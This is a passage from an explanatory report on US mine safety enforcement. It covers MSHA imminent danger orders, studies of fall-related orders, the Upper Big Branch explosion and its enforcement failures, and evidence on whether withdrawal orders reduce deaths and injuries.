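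These were still proposals in autumn 2026. MSHA reopened the comment period in August, according to J. J. Keller's *MSHA seeks additional feedback on mine roof control, ventilation proposals* (2026), and held online hearings on the roof and ventilation rules in September.

The proposals do not concern imminent danger orders, but an operator could try to extend the Appointments Clause argument to inspectors, since closing a mine is at least as serious a use of federal authority as adding a requirement to a roof plan. MSHA's other two objections would not apply well to these orders, because Congress gave inspectors the power to issue them in the Mine Act and wrote the definition inspectors apply. That doesn't answer the Appointments Clause objection, because Congress cannot waive the Constitution by statute.

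The government could reply that an inspector makes a temporary finding about one hazard, while a District Manager can impose a lasting requirement. It is unclear whether a court would accept that distinction when the temporary finding can stop a whole mine. If the court rejected it, Congress could probably solve the problem by having the Secretary of Labor appoint the inspectors personally.

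## What inspectors used the power for: 1,999 orders from 2010 to 2017

Orders that stop a whole mine seem to be rare, at least outside the coal industry. The best evidence is a study of 1,999 imminent danger orders that MSHA issued from 2010 to 2017 at metal and nonmetal mines. MSHA uses that term for all mines except coal mines, including gold mines, stone quarries and gravel pits. Inspectors issued about half of the orders because someone could have fallen, often from the top of a truck.

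In *Analysis of Fall-Related Imminent Danger Orders in the Metal/Nonmetal Mining Sector* (2020), Hrica, Eiter and colleagues at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, used the orders to find out how falls happen. Accident reports often leave out what the worker was doing just beforehand, but an inspector who writes an order describes the dangerous situation before anyone gets hurt. Surface mines received 1,793 of the orders (90%) and underground mines the other 206.

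### How the researchers sorted the orders

MSHA's public records included the inspector's short description of each danger but did not sort the orders by type of hazard. Two researchers therefore read all 1,999 descriptions separately, assigned each one to a category from MSHA's accident classification system, then compared their answers and settled the differences. MSHA normally uses these categories to record what caused an injury, but the researchers used them to record what had contributed most to the inspector's decision.

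| Hazard | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or fall of a person | 1,007 | 50.4% |
| Powered haulage | 393 | 19.7% |
| Other | 247 | 12.4% |
| Fall of a working face, side wall or highwall | 91 | 4.6% |
| Hoisting | 74 | 3.7% |
| Machinery | 58 | 2.9% |
| Electrical | 43 | 2.2% |
| Inundation | 21 | 1.1% |
| Falling, rolling or sliding rock or other material | 20 | 1.0% |
| Fall of the roof | 14 | 0.7% |
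| Explosives | 11 | 0.6% |
| Ignition or explosion of gas or dust | 11 | 0.6% |
| Exploding pressure vessels | 5 | 0.3% |
| Handling material | 2 | 0.1% |
| Fire | 1 | 0.1% |
| Hand tools | 1 | 0.1% |

Powered haulage covers the vehicles and conveyors that move material around a mine, so the truck without brakes at Blue Bayou's gravel pit would presumably fall into this category. "Other" is the third-largest category, with about one order in eight, and the study does not break it down.

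Only 11 orders were for exploding gas and dust, the subject of so many court cases. That figure is a poor guide to coal mines, which the study left out and where methane and coal dust are much more common. But a quarry manager who learned about imminent danger from the Commission's methane decisions would be misled about what inspectors usually write orders for.

### People working at height without a harness

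All 1,007 orders in the first category concerned falls. A second round of coding recorded why the inspector acted, where the person was standing, what they were doing and, if the inspector noted it, how far the person could have fallen.

In most cases, the main reason was that fall protection, usually a harness and a line attached to something solid, was missing or misused. Hrica and colleagues put the share at 84%, but that is out of 1,057 entries, because they counted 50 orders twice when these fitted two categories. The share of the 1,007 actual orders is about 88%.

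Most of these workers were not using fall protection. In 44 entries the worker wore a harness but had not attached it, and in 19 the worker used it wrongly, for instance with a line too long for the drop. In 81 entries the mine had provided no safe way to reach the work, such as stairs or a ladder, which was the most common problem apart from fall protection.

The researchers also graded how complicated each situation was. In 82.7% of the entries, one basic safety step would have been enough, usually putting on and attaching a harness. Another 16.8% needed at least two steps, such as switching off a conveyor and locking the switch, then wearing a harness to climb onto the conveyor. Only five entries, less than 1%, required special knowledge of the task or the place.

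Trucks accounted for the largest share of the fall orders, at 29%. Drivers climbed up to pull a tarp over the load or to open and close a hatch, and others shoveled or leveled the material. Conveyors accounted for 15%, the screens that sort rock by size for 8%, and crushers and highwalls for 6% each. On the conveyors, screens and crushers, people were mostly doing maintenance and repairs. At the highwalls they were mostly drilling, though two orders there involved people who were idle, for example on a lunch or coffee break.

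For the main activities in these five places, the study tabulates 356 cases in which the inspector recorded how high up the person was. About half were between five and ten feet, and only 49 were above 15 feet. In 22 cases the person was five feet up or less. A fall from that height can still kill, particularly into a crusher, but some of these orders may have been hard to justify under the statute's standard of "death or serious physical harm".

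Two-thirds of the people involved were the mine's own workers. Contractors made up 15% and customers or delivery staff 12%, many of them truck drivers. Managers were involved in 4% of cases, either because they were in danger themselves or because they were present. In October 2015 inspectors ordered away a blasting foreman who was working without fall protection near a 50-foot highwall at the Marigold gold mine in Nevada, according to ISHN's *MSHA announces results of October impact inspections*. Workers are probably less likely to wear a harness if their foreman doesn't.

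The descriptions give only weak support for blaming the workers, even though the missing step was simple. In 778 entries, the description shows only that the person had no fall protection on, which leaves open whether the mine had offered any. A bit more than 12% of the orders described a mine that had failed to provide safe access or usable equipment, and the true share could be higher. An order gets one driver down from his truck but doesn't give the next driver a safe place to stand. Hrica and colleagues recommend changing the work itself, for example by building stations where drivers can cover a load without climbing on it.

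A more general weakness of the study is that it counts only what inspectors noticed. Someone standing on a truck is visible from across a quarry, but a worn brake or a crack at the top of a highwall usually isn't. The researchers warn that inspectors and districts probably differ in what they treat as imminent danger, and that some may have concentrated on falls. Slips and falls accounted for half of these orders but only 11% of deaths at US mines from 2006 to 2015, a figure that includes coal mines.

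### How safety managers recognize an imminent danger

Mines' own examiners also have to make this judgment. Federal rules require metal and nonmetal mines to examine their workplaces, and if the examiner finds a condition that may be an imminent danger, the operator must withdraw everyone except the exempt groups from the area. Eiter and colleagues asked how mines prepare their workers to recognize imminent dangers.

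The researchers interviewed nine health and safety professionals, eight men and one woman, between December 2016 and May 2017. Most came from surface stone, sand and gravel operations, and the nine had worked in mining for between four and 45 years. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers asked for examples of imminent danger, and asked what set those examples apart from lesser hazards and how miners told the difference.

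Everyone agreed that once a miner has recognized the danger, the next steps are to get people out of the area and then call the supervisor. They agreed much less on how to recognize it. Five of the nine had no process for this, two relied on training, and two used some form of assessment. At one of the mines that used an assessment, managers and safety staff looked at the situation together. At the other, any risk rated "red" required immediate action.

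The researchers sorted the examples into classes according to what a miner would have needed to do or know:

- *Lack of following procedures*: the miner skipped one standard step, such as blocking up a loader bucket before working under it.
- *Ignoring the complexity*: the job needed several precautions at once. Two men replacing conveyor rollers from a bucket lift had attached their harnesses to the bucket, but one unhooked his to climb onto a catwalk, and neither had switched off the belt and locked it out.
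- *Limited specialized knowledge*: only someone with particular expertise would have seen the danger. One participant explained that a cracked limestone wall can be sound because friction holds the blocks together, but that a wet patch is a warning because water lets them slide.

The researchers checked these classes against MSHA's orders at metal and nonmetal mines from 2013 to 2015. They left out 13 orders written in Spanish and one with too little detail. Of the remaining 797, they put 516 (65%) in the first class, 131 (16%) in the second and 150 (19%) in the third.

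The safety managers had described the first class as "easy" to identify. The 65% doesn't show that they were wrong, though Eiter and colleagues took it as a sign that they were. A driver may know that he should wear a harness and skip it because the job takes two minutes. The researchers mention complacency as a possible reason, which is different from failing to recognize a hazard. Inspectors are also more likely to find hazards that are easy to identify, which would raise their share of the orders.

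Together, the two studies suggest that orders for other hazards differ considerably from orders for falls. Special knowledge mattered in 19% of all orders but in less than 1% of the fall entries. If falls made up about half of the orders from 2013 to 2015, as they did over the longer period, more than a third of the remaining orders required special knowledge and slightly under half were for a single missing step. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the man on the truck is not typical of all the orders inspectors issue under section 107(a).

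Nine interviews are also too few to show how many mines have no method. The participants came from one part of the industry, and coal mines may well do better. Still, MSHA had given them little guidance. Its policy manual called imminence a judgment to make "in light of all relevant circumstances", which is hard to turn into a checklist.

### How many orders there are

MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set* starts in January 2000 and lists each order's mine, operator or contractor, state and dates, and whether the mine produces coal. It omits vacated orders, so it understates how often inspectors used the power and cannot be used to calculate what share of their orders were mistaken. It also includes only orders with 107(a) as the "primary action code", according to MSHA's data page. A separate MSHA listing begins in July 2010.

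The published counts fit together only loosely:

| Period | What MSHA or the researchers counted | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | All orders at metal and nonmetal mines | 1,821 | 260 |
| 2013–2015 | The same | 811 | 270 |
| 2010–2017 | The same | 1,999 | 250 |
| 2010–2017 | Those that involved fall protection | About 885 | 111 |
| January 2019–June 2020 | Orders for working at height without fall protection | 92 | 61 |
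| 2022–2024 | Fall protection violations issued along with an order | 228 | 76 |

Subtracting the first total from the third leaves 178 orders for 2017, well below the earlier average. But the two research teams took their data about a year apart, and MSHA may have vacated a few orders in between.

Policy may explain part of the variation. After a rise in deaths at metal and nonmetal mines, MSHA indicated in May 2014 that it would make greater use of imminent danger orders, according to the trade magazine Aggregates Manager. It is hard to tell whether it did. The years 2013 to 2015 averaged 270 orders, compared with about 250 in the other years up to 2016. But if the researchers used the listing that begins in July 2010, their first year covers only six months, and adjusting for that raises the average for the other years to almost 290, above the 2013 to 2015 figure.

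The last two rows come from safety alerts and suggest that inspectors now write fewer orders about fall protection than they did in the 2010s. The figure of 92 comes from MSHA's *Fall Protection June 2020* (2020), which again lists truck drivers as the most common case, followed by maintenance and quarry staff. It covers the first months of the pandemic, which may have reduced inspections. The figure of 228 comes from MSHA's *Fall Protection* (2025) and counts violations, so it excludes orders with no citation attached. Neither alert explains the apparent decline, which could reflect better habits, fewer inspections or a different view of what justifies an order.

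Inspectors do not issue an imminent danger order for every fall protection violation. According to the later alert, MSHA found 767 such violations from 2022 to 2024, and 70% of them came without an order. In some of these cases there may have been nobody to order down, for example if the inspector found a damaged harness or learned about the work afterwards.

No similar study covers coal orders alongside these. MSHA's yearly summaries, the *Fact Sheets*, combine imminent danger orders with section 104 orders as "elevated enforcement". One would have to count the individual records to find the split between coal and other mines, or the total for each year up to 2026.

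### How long they last

The published figures also don't give the usual length of an order, and the data set has only partial information about it. According to MSHA's *107(a) Orders Issued Definition File*, the data set records the dates on which an order began and ended, but not the times. A three-minute order and an eight-hour order therefore look the same if each began and ended on the same date, while an order that ran from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. looks like a day's closure.

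Most orders about falls probably end quickly, because the person can climb down at once and the remedy is often a harness. Methane orders can also end quickly. At the Oak Grove coal mine in Alabama, workers were already adjusting a ventilation curtain when the inspector issued the order. The mine's owner said the methane readings fell to an acceptable level "within minutes", and Schmidt reports in *Methane leads to imminent danger orders* that MSHA then ended the order.

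The orders that reached the Commission lasted from a few moments (the plumber under the conveyor) to eight weeks (the scoops at Cottonwood). Contested orders tend to be costly ones, so they are a poor guide to the average order.

### When the dangerous area is a whole mine

An order can also stop production across a mine. An inspector at the Van Lear coal mine in Kentucky issued one after finding too much methane near two sets of mining machinery. Nobody was hurt. Schmidt reports in *Alliance racks up more imminent danger orders* that the owner told investors the scope of the order had stopped production. It is unclear how often this happens, because MSHA's data set does not record how much of a mine an order covered or how many people had to leave.

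The same statutory words cover Van Lear and a driver standing on his load, so the area under an order can be the top of one truck or a mine with 85 people underground. The inspector at the truck can see the whole danger, and if he is wrong, the driver loses a few minutes. An inspector who closes a mine over gas often has to infer the danger from a few readings, and a mistake is far more disruptive.

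Most of the case law comes from disputes over these larger interruptions. The plumber's case is the exception, and the Commission was more lenient there than in its 1991 decision on the scoops. An inspector who finds someone working without a harness high above a crusher would usually satisfy either test.

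## The Upper Big Branch explosion of 2010

The Upper Big Branch coal mine exploded on April 5, 2010, killing 29 miners and seriously injuring two. It was the deadliest American coal mine disaster in almost 40 years. In the 15 months before the explosion, inspectors had issued 63 withdrawal orders at the mine, but only one was an imminent danger order.

The mine is in Montcoal, West Virginia, and belonged to Performance Coal Company, a subsidiary of Massey Energy. MSHA investigated the company and its own inspectors separately. *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion* (Page, Watkins and colleagues, December 2011) concluded that Massey's unlawful practices were the root cause. MSHA's *Internal Review of MSHA's Actions at the Upper Big Branch Mine-South* (2012) listed many mistakes by inspectors and their managers but found no evidence that these had caused the explosion. MSHA had an interest in that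 conclusion, so the mistakes it admitted are the more persuasive part of the review. The subtitle of McAteer's *Upper Big Branch* (2011), the report of an independent panel appointed by West Virginia's governor, calls the explosion "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices".

### How a small fire became a coal dust explosion

Upper Big Branch had a longwall face about 1,000 feet wide. A shearer, a machine with large rotating drums, cut the coal as it moved along the face. At one end, called the tailgate, a tunnel carried air away. Page and colleagues reconstructed the explosion in four steps:

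1. Methane, probably from cracks in the floor, collected near the tailgate. Part of the tunnel's roof had fallen and restricted the airflow that should have carried the gas away.
2. The shearer was cutting sandstone as well as coal. Two of its bits had worn flat, and friction probably left streaks of hot metal on the rock. Seven water-spray nozzles were missing, so the spray could neither cool the streaks nor push methane away from the drums. A small amount of gas caught fire.
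3. Someone switched off the shearer by remote control just before 3:00 p.m., and the miners near it began to leave. The fire burned for up to two minutes, probably behind the shields that held up the roof, and then reached a larger pocket of gas with about 300 cubic feet of methane in it.
4. On its own, that methane would have burned out in about half a second, after the flame had traveled some 140 feet. But the blast threw coal dust into the air and ignited it. The dust explosion spread through the northern part of the mine and killed miners as far as 5,000 feet away.

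The investigators also found evidence that a sudden flood of methane did not cause the whole explosion. Inspectors could have done much less to prevent an explosion caused that way. The flames had filled about 31 million cubic feet of tunnels. Without coal dust, explosive gas would have had to fill almost 52,000 feet of tunnel to produce that much flame, and the pressure would have done far more damage than the investigators found. Two hours after the explosion, company officials near the face measured no more than 0.3% methane.

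Coal dust builds up over days and weeks. According to the investigators, mixing enough rock dust into it would have confined the explosion to the area around the tailgate.

### What inspectors saw and what they missed

In the five weeks before the explosion, inspectors cited five accumulations of dust along conveyor belts, four of them in areas that the explosion later reached, but they overlooked the accumulations in the tailgate tunnels. They also took no dust samples in several newly mined areas because they were following an outdated procedure. MSHA had told them to judge the rock dust in older areas by eye, although studies had shown that this was unreliable. After the explosion, investigators took 1,353 samples in the affected area, and 90.5% failed to meet the rock dust standard.

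MSHA staff could also have seen that the tailgate tunnel did not have enough roof support. A plan that MSHA approved in December 2009 required two rows of extra bolts or posts, where the old plan had allowed one row of posts. Investigators later found no such bolts and only enough posts for one row. MSHA staff went through the tunnel at least four times in March without noticing the missing supports. One of them, a ventilation specialist, had read only the ventilation plan before going in. Another, an inspector with about 22 months at MSHA, had never been in that tunnel before. He could not recall checking the roof supports, although he counted his visit as a full inspection of the tunnel.

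Inspectors had little chance of finding the methane that exploded, because it probably came out of the floor that day. They had visited the working longwall face 16 times, most recently on March 23, and had never measured more than 0.10% methane. But MSHA could have known that the floor might release gas. Methane had come up through it in 2003 and 2004, and an earlier longwall had had an explosion in 1997. MSHA's own engineers suggested precautions in 2004, but the district office never required them. By 2009 the managers who knew about the earlier releases had left, and the files their successors used did not include the engineers' reports.

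The worn bits and missing sprays were visible only to someone standing at the shearer. The last inspector there had left 13 days earlier, and the machine's condition then is unclear. Massey noted the practice of removing sprays in its internal production books, but inspectors never saw those books.

### One imminent danger order in 15 months

MSHA's review team counted the citations and orders at Upper Big Branch by type, leaving out those that MSHA or a judge later vacated:

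| Type | 2009 | January 1 to April 5, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 104(a) citations | 460 | 117 |
| 104(d) citations, unwarrantable failure | 1 | 0 |
| 104(d) orders, unwarrantable failure | 49 | 6 |
| 104(b) orders, failure to abate | 4 | 1 |
| 104(g) orders, untrained miners | 1 | 0 |
| 103(j) and 103(k) orders, accidents | 1 | 0 |
| 107(a) orders, imminent danger | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 517 | 124 |

Enforcement at Upper Big Branch before the explosion does not look lenient. In the six months before it, inspectors found unwarrantable failures there more than nine times as often, per hour of inspection, as at the country's other longwall mines. MSHA proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties for 684 violations over 18 months, or about $1,900 per violation.

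The single imminent danger order is also unsurprising. From October 2008 to the day of the explosion, inspectors issued 153,300 citations and orders at all US coal mines, of which 360, or roughly 240 a year, were imminent danger orders. If the share were the same at Upper Big Branch, a mine with that many citations and orders would have received one or two imminent danger orders.

The orders stopped work, at least briefly. On March 9, 2010, MSHA sent teams to three sections of the mine at once because of its continuing ventilation problems. At the longwall, the ventilation specialist found a solid wall where the plan called for an adjustable opening. The wall kept fresh air from reaching the tailgate tunnel. He issued an unwarrantable failure order, and the longwall stood idle for two days. On March 11 Massey submitted a change to its ventilation plan, MSHA approved it the same day, and the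 longwall restarted. Five days later a district supervisor called Massey's corporate managers to complain that the mine was still not dealing with its ventilation problems.

An imminent danger order on March 9 would have stopped the same machine and could have ended just as quickly. The people who could have issued one were standing in the tunnel whose roof later fell and did not see that half of the extra support was missing.

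### Warnings from the front gate

Whenever an inspector arrived, Massey's guards alerted the dispatcher, who told the foremen underground by radio or mine phone. Several dispatchers testified that managers had ordered them to do this and that there would be consequences if they didn't.

An inspector needs time to travel from the gate to a working section underground, and the crews used it to hide or fix hazards. They spread rock dust and tightened ventilation curtains. Managers also redirected air to the section the inspector was going to visit, which left less for miners elsewhere. If a crew could not fix a problem in time, the foreman shut the section down, so the inspector never saw it producing coal.

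Two inspectors heard guards announce their presence, and five suspected that people on the surface were warning miners underground. One inspector and a specialist told a guard to stop, and the specialist reported it to supervisors. But no inspector issued a citation for these warnings at Upper Big Branch before the explosion. MSHA's policy manual did not explain which company actions counted as illegal notice, and only three coal companies in the country received citations for it in those 18 months.

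Advance warning of inspections seriously weakens a power that depends on what the inspector finds. If a section is always freshly rock-dusted and well ventilated by the time he arrives, he will see no danger there. Four miners on a well-behaved crew may tell him otherwise, but only if they are willing to talk.

Before the explosion, MSHA had received no complaint about conditions underground at Upper Big Branch since June 2006. The mine had no union or other miners' representative, and miners testified that they expected to be fired for speaking up. One foreman said he had heard the superintendent relay the company president's threat to fire a whole crew that had stopped to fix its ventilation. Dean Jones, that crew's foreman, died in the explosion.

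### The records inspectors had and the ones they didn't

The law requires a mine's own examiners to look for hazards and record them in books that inspectors can read. Page and colleagues found that Massey kept a second set of books for production and maintenance, which recorded some hazards missing from the official ones. Some required checks never took place. The examiner responsible for the tunnels that carried gas away from the longwall had not switched on his methane detector since March 18. Massey also left injuries out of its reports to MSHA. An audit raised the mine's 2009 rate of injuries that kept miners off work from 5.81 to 10.24 per 200,000 hours.

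But the official books also contained hundreds of entries from the four months before the explosion that showed how long hazards had gone uncorrected. MSHA's review team found that inspectors had not made good use of these entries, either to guide their inspections or to judge how negligent the company had been. This suggests that Massey's concealment doesn't explain everything, since the company had handed over some of the evidence itself.

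Inexperience was part of the reason. All but one of the lead inspectors at the mine had joined MSHA after a series of disasters in 2006, when the agency was rebuilding its staff after years of budget cuts. They had between 13 and 52 months of experience at MSHA, and it takes about two years to train an inspector fully. MSHA's instructions to its coal inspectors ran to more than 4,500 pages. The agency also had too few inspectors, so specialists had to help with routine inspections and had less time to give technical advice.

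All six regular inspections in the 18 months before the explosion left out parts of the mine, although the Mine Act requires MSHA to inspect the whole mine each time. Supervisors approved the inspections anyway, usually weeks after the next one had started. Most of the missed areas had nothing to do with the explosion, but some were part of the system that carried gas away from the longwall.

Experienced inspectors also had gaps in their training. Days before the explosion, the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits MSHA, reported these gaps in *Journeyman Mine Inspectors Do Not Receive Required Periodic Retraining* (2010). According to a summary on GovLoop, a website for government employees, 56% of experienced inspectors had missed required courses in a two-year cycle that began in 2006, and MSHA had not punished anyone for it.

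### Stronger powers that MSHA did not use

Eight orders at Upper Big Branch, all for breaches of the ventilation plan, met MSHA's criteria for review as "flagrant" violations, which carry a penalty of up to $220,000 each. The district office was supposed to send them to headquarters but didn't. MSHA proposed penalties totaling a little over $240,000 for the eight orders, when the maximum would have been $1.76 million. The district also lacked the staff to investigate six cases in which managers might have knowingly broken the rules.

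A more serious failure concerned section 104(e), which covers mines with a pattern of violations. The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General found in *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (2010) that MSHA had never successfully used this power, which Congress created in 1977. In Senate testimony, the office blamed a lack of leadership and priority. It also said that MSHA had at times limited how many mines each district would monitor for a pattern, which may have excluded ten mines for reasons unrelated to safety.

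In December 2007 MSHA warned the company that Upper Big Branch had a potential pattern of violations and would have to cut its rate of significant and substantial violations by 30% to avoid a pattern notice. The rate fell by 51% in the first three months of 2008, so MSHA issued no notice. In 2009 inspectors found far more violations at the mine than in any of the previous nine years.

MSHA screened mines again using violations up to August 31, 2009. A programming error left out eight of Upper Big Branch's citations, and the mine did not appear on the list. MSHA discovered the mistake a week after the explosion.

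The timetable makes it doubtful that this error led to the 29 deaths. If MSHA had followed the same steps as in 2007, it would have warned the company late in 2009 and given it until the end of March 2010 to improve, so a pattern notice could hardly have come before April. The warning alone might have helped, since the company had reduced its violations quickly in 2008. But that reduction could have come from safer mining or better concealment, and the violation rate doesn't show which.

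### Too little power or too little information

The March order shows that an inspector could shut down the longwall on the spot. An inspector who recognized the danger there could therefore have stopped work, which suggests that inspectors' powers were not too weak to prevent the explosion.

The legal test for imminent danger probably would not have prevented an order either. In the 1970s, the Seventh Circuit upheld orders over coal dust along conveyor belts. Even under the Commission's stricter 1991 rule, an inspector who found deep coal dust, missing sprays, and a shearer with worn bits cutting sandstone would have had evidence of both fuel and ignition. That evidence would have been stronger than what the inspectors had at Island Creek's mine.

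Missing information better explains why nobody cleared the longwall of miners. Massey hid some of it, and surprise visits could help with that. Other information was available to inspectors who had not read the right plan or had not sampled the dust, and they might have missed it again on a surprise visit. The methane may have appeared only hours before the explosion. MSHA put the mine on its most frequent schedule of spot inspections on Friday, April 2, and the mine exploded the following Monday. An inspector was underground that day, about four miles from where the explosion began, but left before it happened.

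Withdrawal orders were a weak power because each one ended once the company had dealt with the hazard in question, so Upper Big Branch could receive 63 of them and keep breaking the same rules. The mine produced more than three times as much coal in 2009 as in 2008, helped by the new longwall. More imminent danger orders would have made little difference, because they end in the same way. MSHA needed powers that depended on the company's record to deal with a company that fixed a hazard for the inspector and then let it return. It already had such powers but was not using them effectively.

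### Surprise inspections

MSHA began "impact inspections" in April 2010 at mines with poor records or particular problems. It sends a team of experienced inspectors to cover much of the mine quickly, before the company has time to hide hazards. By the end of August 2013 it had carried out 656 of these inspections and issued 11,002 citations and 1,019 orders, according to ISHN's *MSHA announces results of August impact inspections* (2013).

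One of them took place on August 1, 2013, at JJ&E Coal's Horse Creek No. 2 mine in West Virginia. Inspectors found loose coal up to 30 inches deep along the whole length of two conveyor belts, with rollers turning in it. The mine's managers had noted almost every day for the previous week that the belts needed cleaning, but there was no sign that anyone had cleaned them. Elsewhere in the mine, miners were bolting the roof where a chemical smoke test showed no air movement.

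The team wrote 36 citations, nine orders under section 104 and an imminent danger order. Unusually, the imminent danger order relied on the way the company ran the mine: inadequate examinations, failure to follow its ventilation and roof plans, recurring hazards, and the number of citations and orders still outstanding. Production resumed on August 13, after the company had corrected the violations and adopted a compliance plan.

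This order had nearly the same effect as a pattern notice. It may well not have survived a challenge, because a long list of old citations does not show that anyone is about to get hurt. The deep coal around moving rollers and the still air are better evidence, but the company could have fixed those without a compliance plan. However, the definition of imminent danger includes practices, and a company that records the same fire hazard every day without removing it plainly has a dangerous practice.

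MSHA also tried to stop companies from warning miners about inspections. In October 2010 it allowed district managers to let inspectors refuse electronic tracking underground, because it could reveal where they were going. In *Solis v. Manalapan Mining Co*, the government asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky to bar a company from giving advance notice, as it had allegedly done on April 19, 2010, two weeks after the explosion. The U.S. Department of Labor announced in *Federal judge hands down preliminary injunction against Rosebud Mining Co. in Pennsylvania* that another judge had issued an injunction against that company, which was accused of giving advance notice at two mines.

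### The first request to close a mine by injunction

Section 108(a)(2) of the Mine Act lets the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an injunction against a company whose pattern of violations is a continuing hazard to miners. The government had never used this power in 33 years, according to LAist's *Labor Dept Asks Court To Close Massey Mine In Ky*. On November 3, 2010, it sought an injunction against Freedom Energy, another Massey subsidiary, which employed about 130 miners at its Mine No. 1 in Pike County, Kentucky.

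Freedom Energy's mine released about 1.8 million cubic feet of methane a day, and six major roof falls had occurred there since August. During eight regular inspections, MSHA had issued 1,952 citations and 81 orders. The U.S. Department of Labor said in *MSHA asks for preliminary injunction against Freedom Energy Mining Co* that these and several meetings with managers had not changed the company's behavior. The department asked the court to close the mine until the company had corrected every hazard and set up a safety program that MSHA approved.

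Massey soon announced that it would close the mine permanently, so the judge never had to decide whether the record justified an injunction. The two sides settled in January 2011, and *US Labor Department, Massey Energy reach settlement agreement* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2011) describes the resulting court order. While miners dismantled the equipment, MSHA could withdraw them immediately for a wide range of hazards and violations. A senior manager had to be at the mine on every shift and countersign the safety examinations. Idled miners would get up to a week's pay, and after that the company had to offer them equivalent work within 60 miles.

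The injunction targeted the repeated violations that withdrawal orders had failed to stop, and the company could be punished for contempt of court if it disobeyed the settlement. But the order took two months to get, even though the company agreed to it and had decided to leave, so an injunction is a poor substitute for an inspector's order when the danger is immediate.

### Criminal convictions

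In October 2011 a federal jury convicted Hughie Elbert Stover, the head of security at Upper Big Branch, of two felonies. Stover had ordered guards to warn of inspections, but the convictions were for telling investigators that company policy forbade such warnings and for telling a miner to dispose of documents the investigators wanted.

Gary May, a superintendent at the mine, pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiring to obstruct MSHA, partly by having miners warned of inspections. In December 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, of conspiring to willfully violate safety standards, but acquitted him of the more serious charges. A judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the maximum for that misdemeanor.

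## Whether the orders make mines safer

American mines have become far less deadly since Congress passed the Mine Act, but nobody seems to have measured how much imminent danger orders contributed. In 1978, the first year MSHA operated under the Act, 242 miners died in accidents, according to MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 28 did.

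The workforce also shrank, so the death rate is a fairer measure. MSHA calculates it per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time workers do in a year. The rate fell from .0422 in 1984, the earliest year in the agency's tables, to .0101 in 2025, or from about 42 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers to about 10.

### Deaths and enforcement since 1984

MSHA also publishes a yearly count of "elevated enforcement actions". It combines imminent danger orders with section 104 orders.

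| Fiscal year | Deaths | Deaths per 200,000 hours | Elevated enforcement actions | Coal mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 164 | .0422 | 5,732 | 5,612 |
| 1988 | 104 | .0288 | 7,766 | 4,808 |
| 1997 | 100 | .0302 | 2,947 | 2,618 |
| 2010 | 65 | .0219 | 6,037 | 1,974 |
| 2016 | 24 | .0089 | 2,200 | 1,328 |
| 2025 | 28 | .0101 | 1,777 | 886 |

The death rate has not clearly risen when inspectors have taken fewer of these actions, which suggests that the actions are not the main thing keeping miners alive. From 1988 to 1997, the number of actions fell by 62% and the death rate hardly changed. By 2010, the number had doubled and the death rate was about a quarter lower, even though that year includes the Upper Big Branch explosion. Over the next six years, the number of actions and the death rate both fell by around 60%.

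The effect of the orders on safety is hard to measure, partly because safety also affects enforcement. Inspectors have fewer reasons to write orders at a safer mine, and they write more orders after a disaster. The number of orders rose from 4,918 in 2009 to 6,037 in 2010.

Injury rates are a weaker guide to safety than death rates. The rate of reported injuries rose from 5.72 per 200,000 hours in 1984 to 9.11 in 1989, while the death rate fell by almost a quarter. It seems more likely that companies began reporting more minor injuries than that mines became both more dangerous and less deadly.

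### Other reasons for the decline

Coal mining was becoming safer long before 1952, when federal inspectors first gained the power to order miners out of a mine. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) shows that the death rate of American coal miners fell steadily from 1900 to 2013, to about 4% of its 1900 level.

The coal industry has also shrunk, from 49% of miners in 1984 to 19% in 2025. Coal mines had a higher death rate than other mines in 1984 (.0472 compared with .0374), but most of the improvement since then took place within both coal and non-coal mining. If both death rates had stayed at their 1984 levels, the shift away from coal would have lowered the overall rate only to about .039, a drop less than a tenth the size of the actual one.

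Mechanization probably explains more. By MSHA's figures, coal output per miner roughly doubled, from about 4,200 tons in 1984 to 8,300 in 2025. Machines can do some of the work that used to put people under a bad roof, although they also create hazards.

Surface mining is safer than underground mining, so moving production to the surface lowers the accident rate even if inspectors have no effect. Between 2004 and early 2007, underground mines had about two and a half times as many accidents per hour worked as surface mines, judging by the averages in Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*.

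The Mine Act and the 1969 coal law also brought more inspections, stricter standards and fines, so national totals cannot show the effect of one kind of order on its own.

### What an order can prevent directly

An order protects the person it removes from danger, but inspectors are rarely at a mine to issue one. In 2025 they spent an average of 21 hours at each metal and nonmetal mine, which is about 1% of the working time of a quarry that operates 2,000 hours a year. They spent an average of 224 hours at each coal mine, which is less than 3% of the year for a mine that runs around the clock.

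If one in every 100 orders at metal and nonmetal mines prevented a death, the orders issued from 2010 to 2017, about 250 a year, would have saved two or three lives annually. An effect of that size would not be visible in the national figures, because deaths at those mines varied between 12 and 30 a year over the same period. The one in 100 rate is a guess, since there is no record of the accidents that orders prevented.

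The orders can have a larger effect only if they change what mine operators do when no inspector is present. An operator might fix a hazard properly after receiving one order, or take more care because it fears another.

### Whether stricter enforcement reduces injuries

Companies have good reason to fear a withdrawal order, because stopping production usually costs far more than a fine. *Data Mining Mining Data* (Kniesner and Leeth, 2003) studied underground coal mines from 1983 to 1997 and found that the average initial fine for a citation was $184 in 2002 dollars, with 95% below $447.

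The two economists also recorded how long 6,086 imminent danger orders at these mines lasted. Half ended within a day, but a quarter lasted at least eight days and 5% lasted at least 178 days. The longest lasted almost 13 years, so some of the very long orders presumably covered areas the company had no plans to reopen.

It is hard to tell whether such orders reduce injuries, because injuries also bring inspectors to a mine. When Kniesner and Leeth looked at each mine's own enforcement, they never found that more enforcement led to fewer injuries. They therefore tested whether injuries at a mine fell when inspectors issued more withdrawal orders and fines at *other* mines in the same MSHA district. This should capture deterrence, since managers hear about enforcement at nearby mines.

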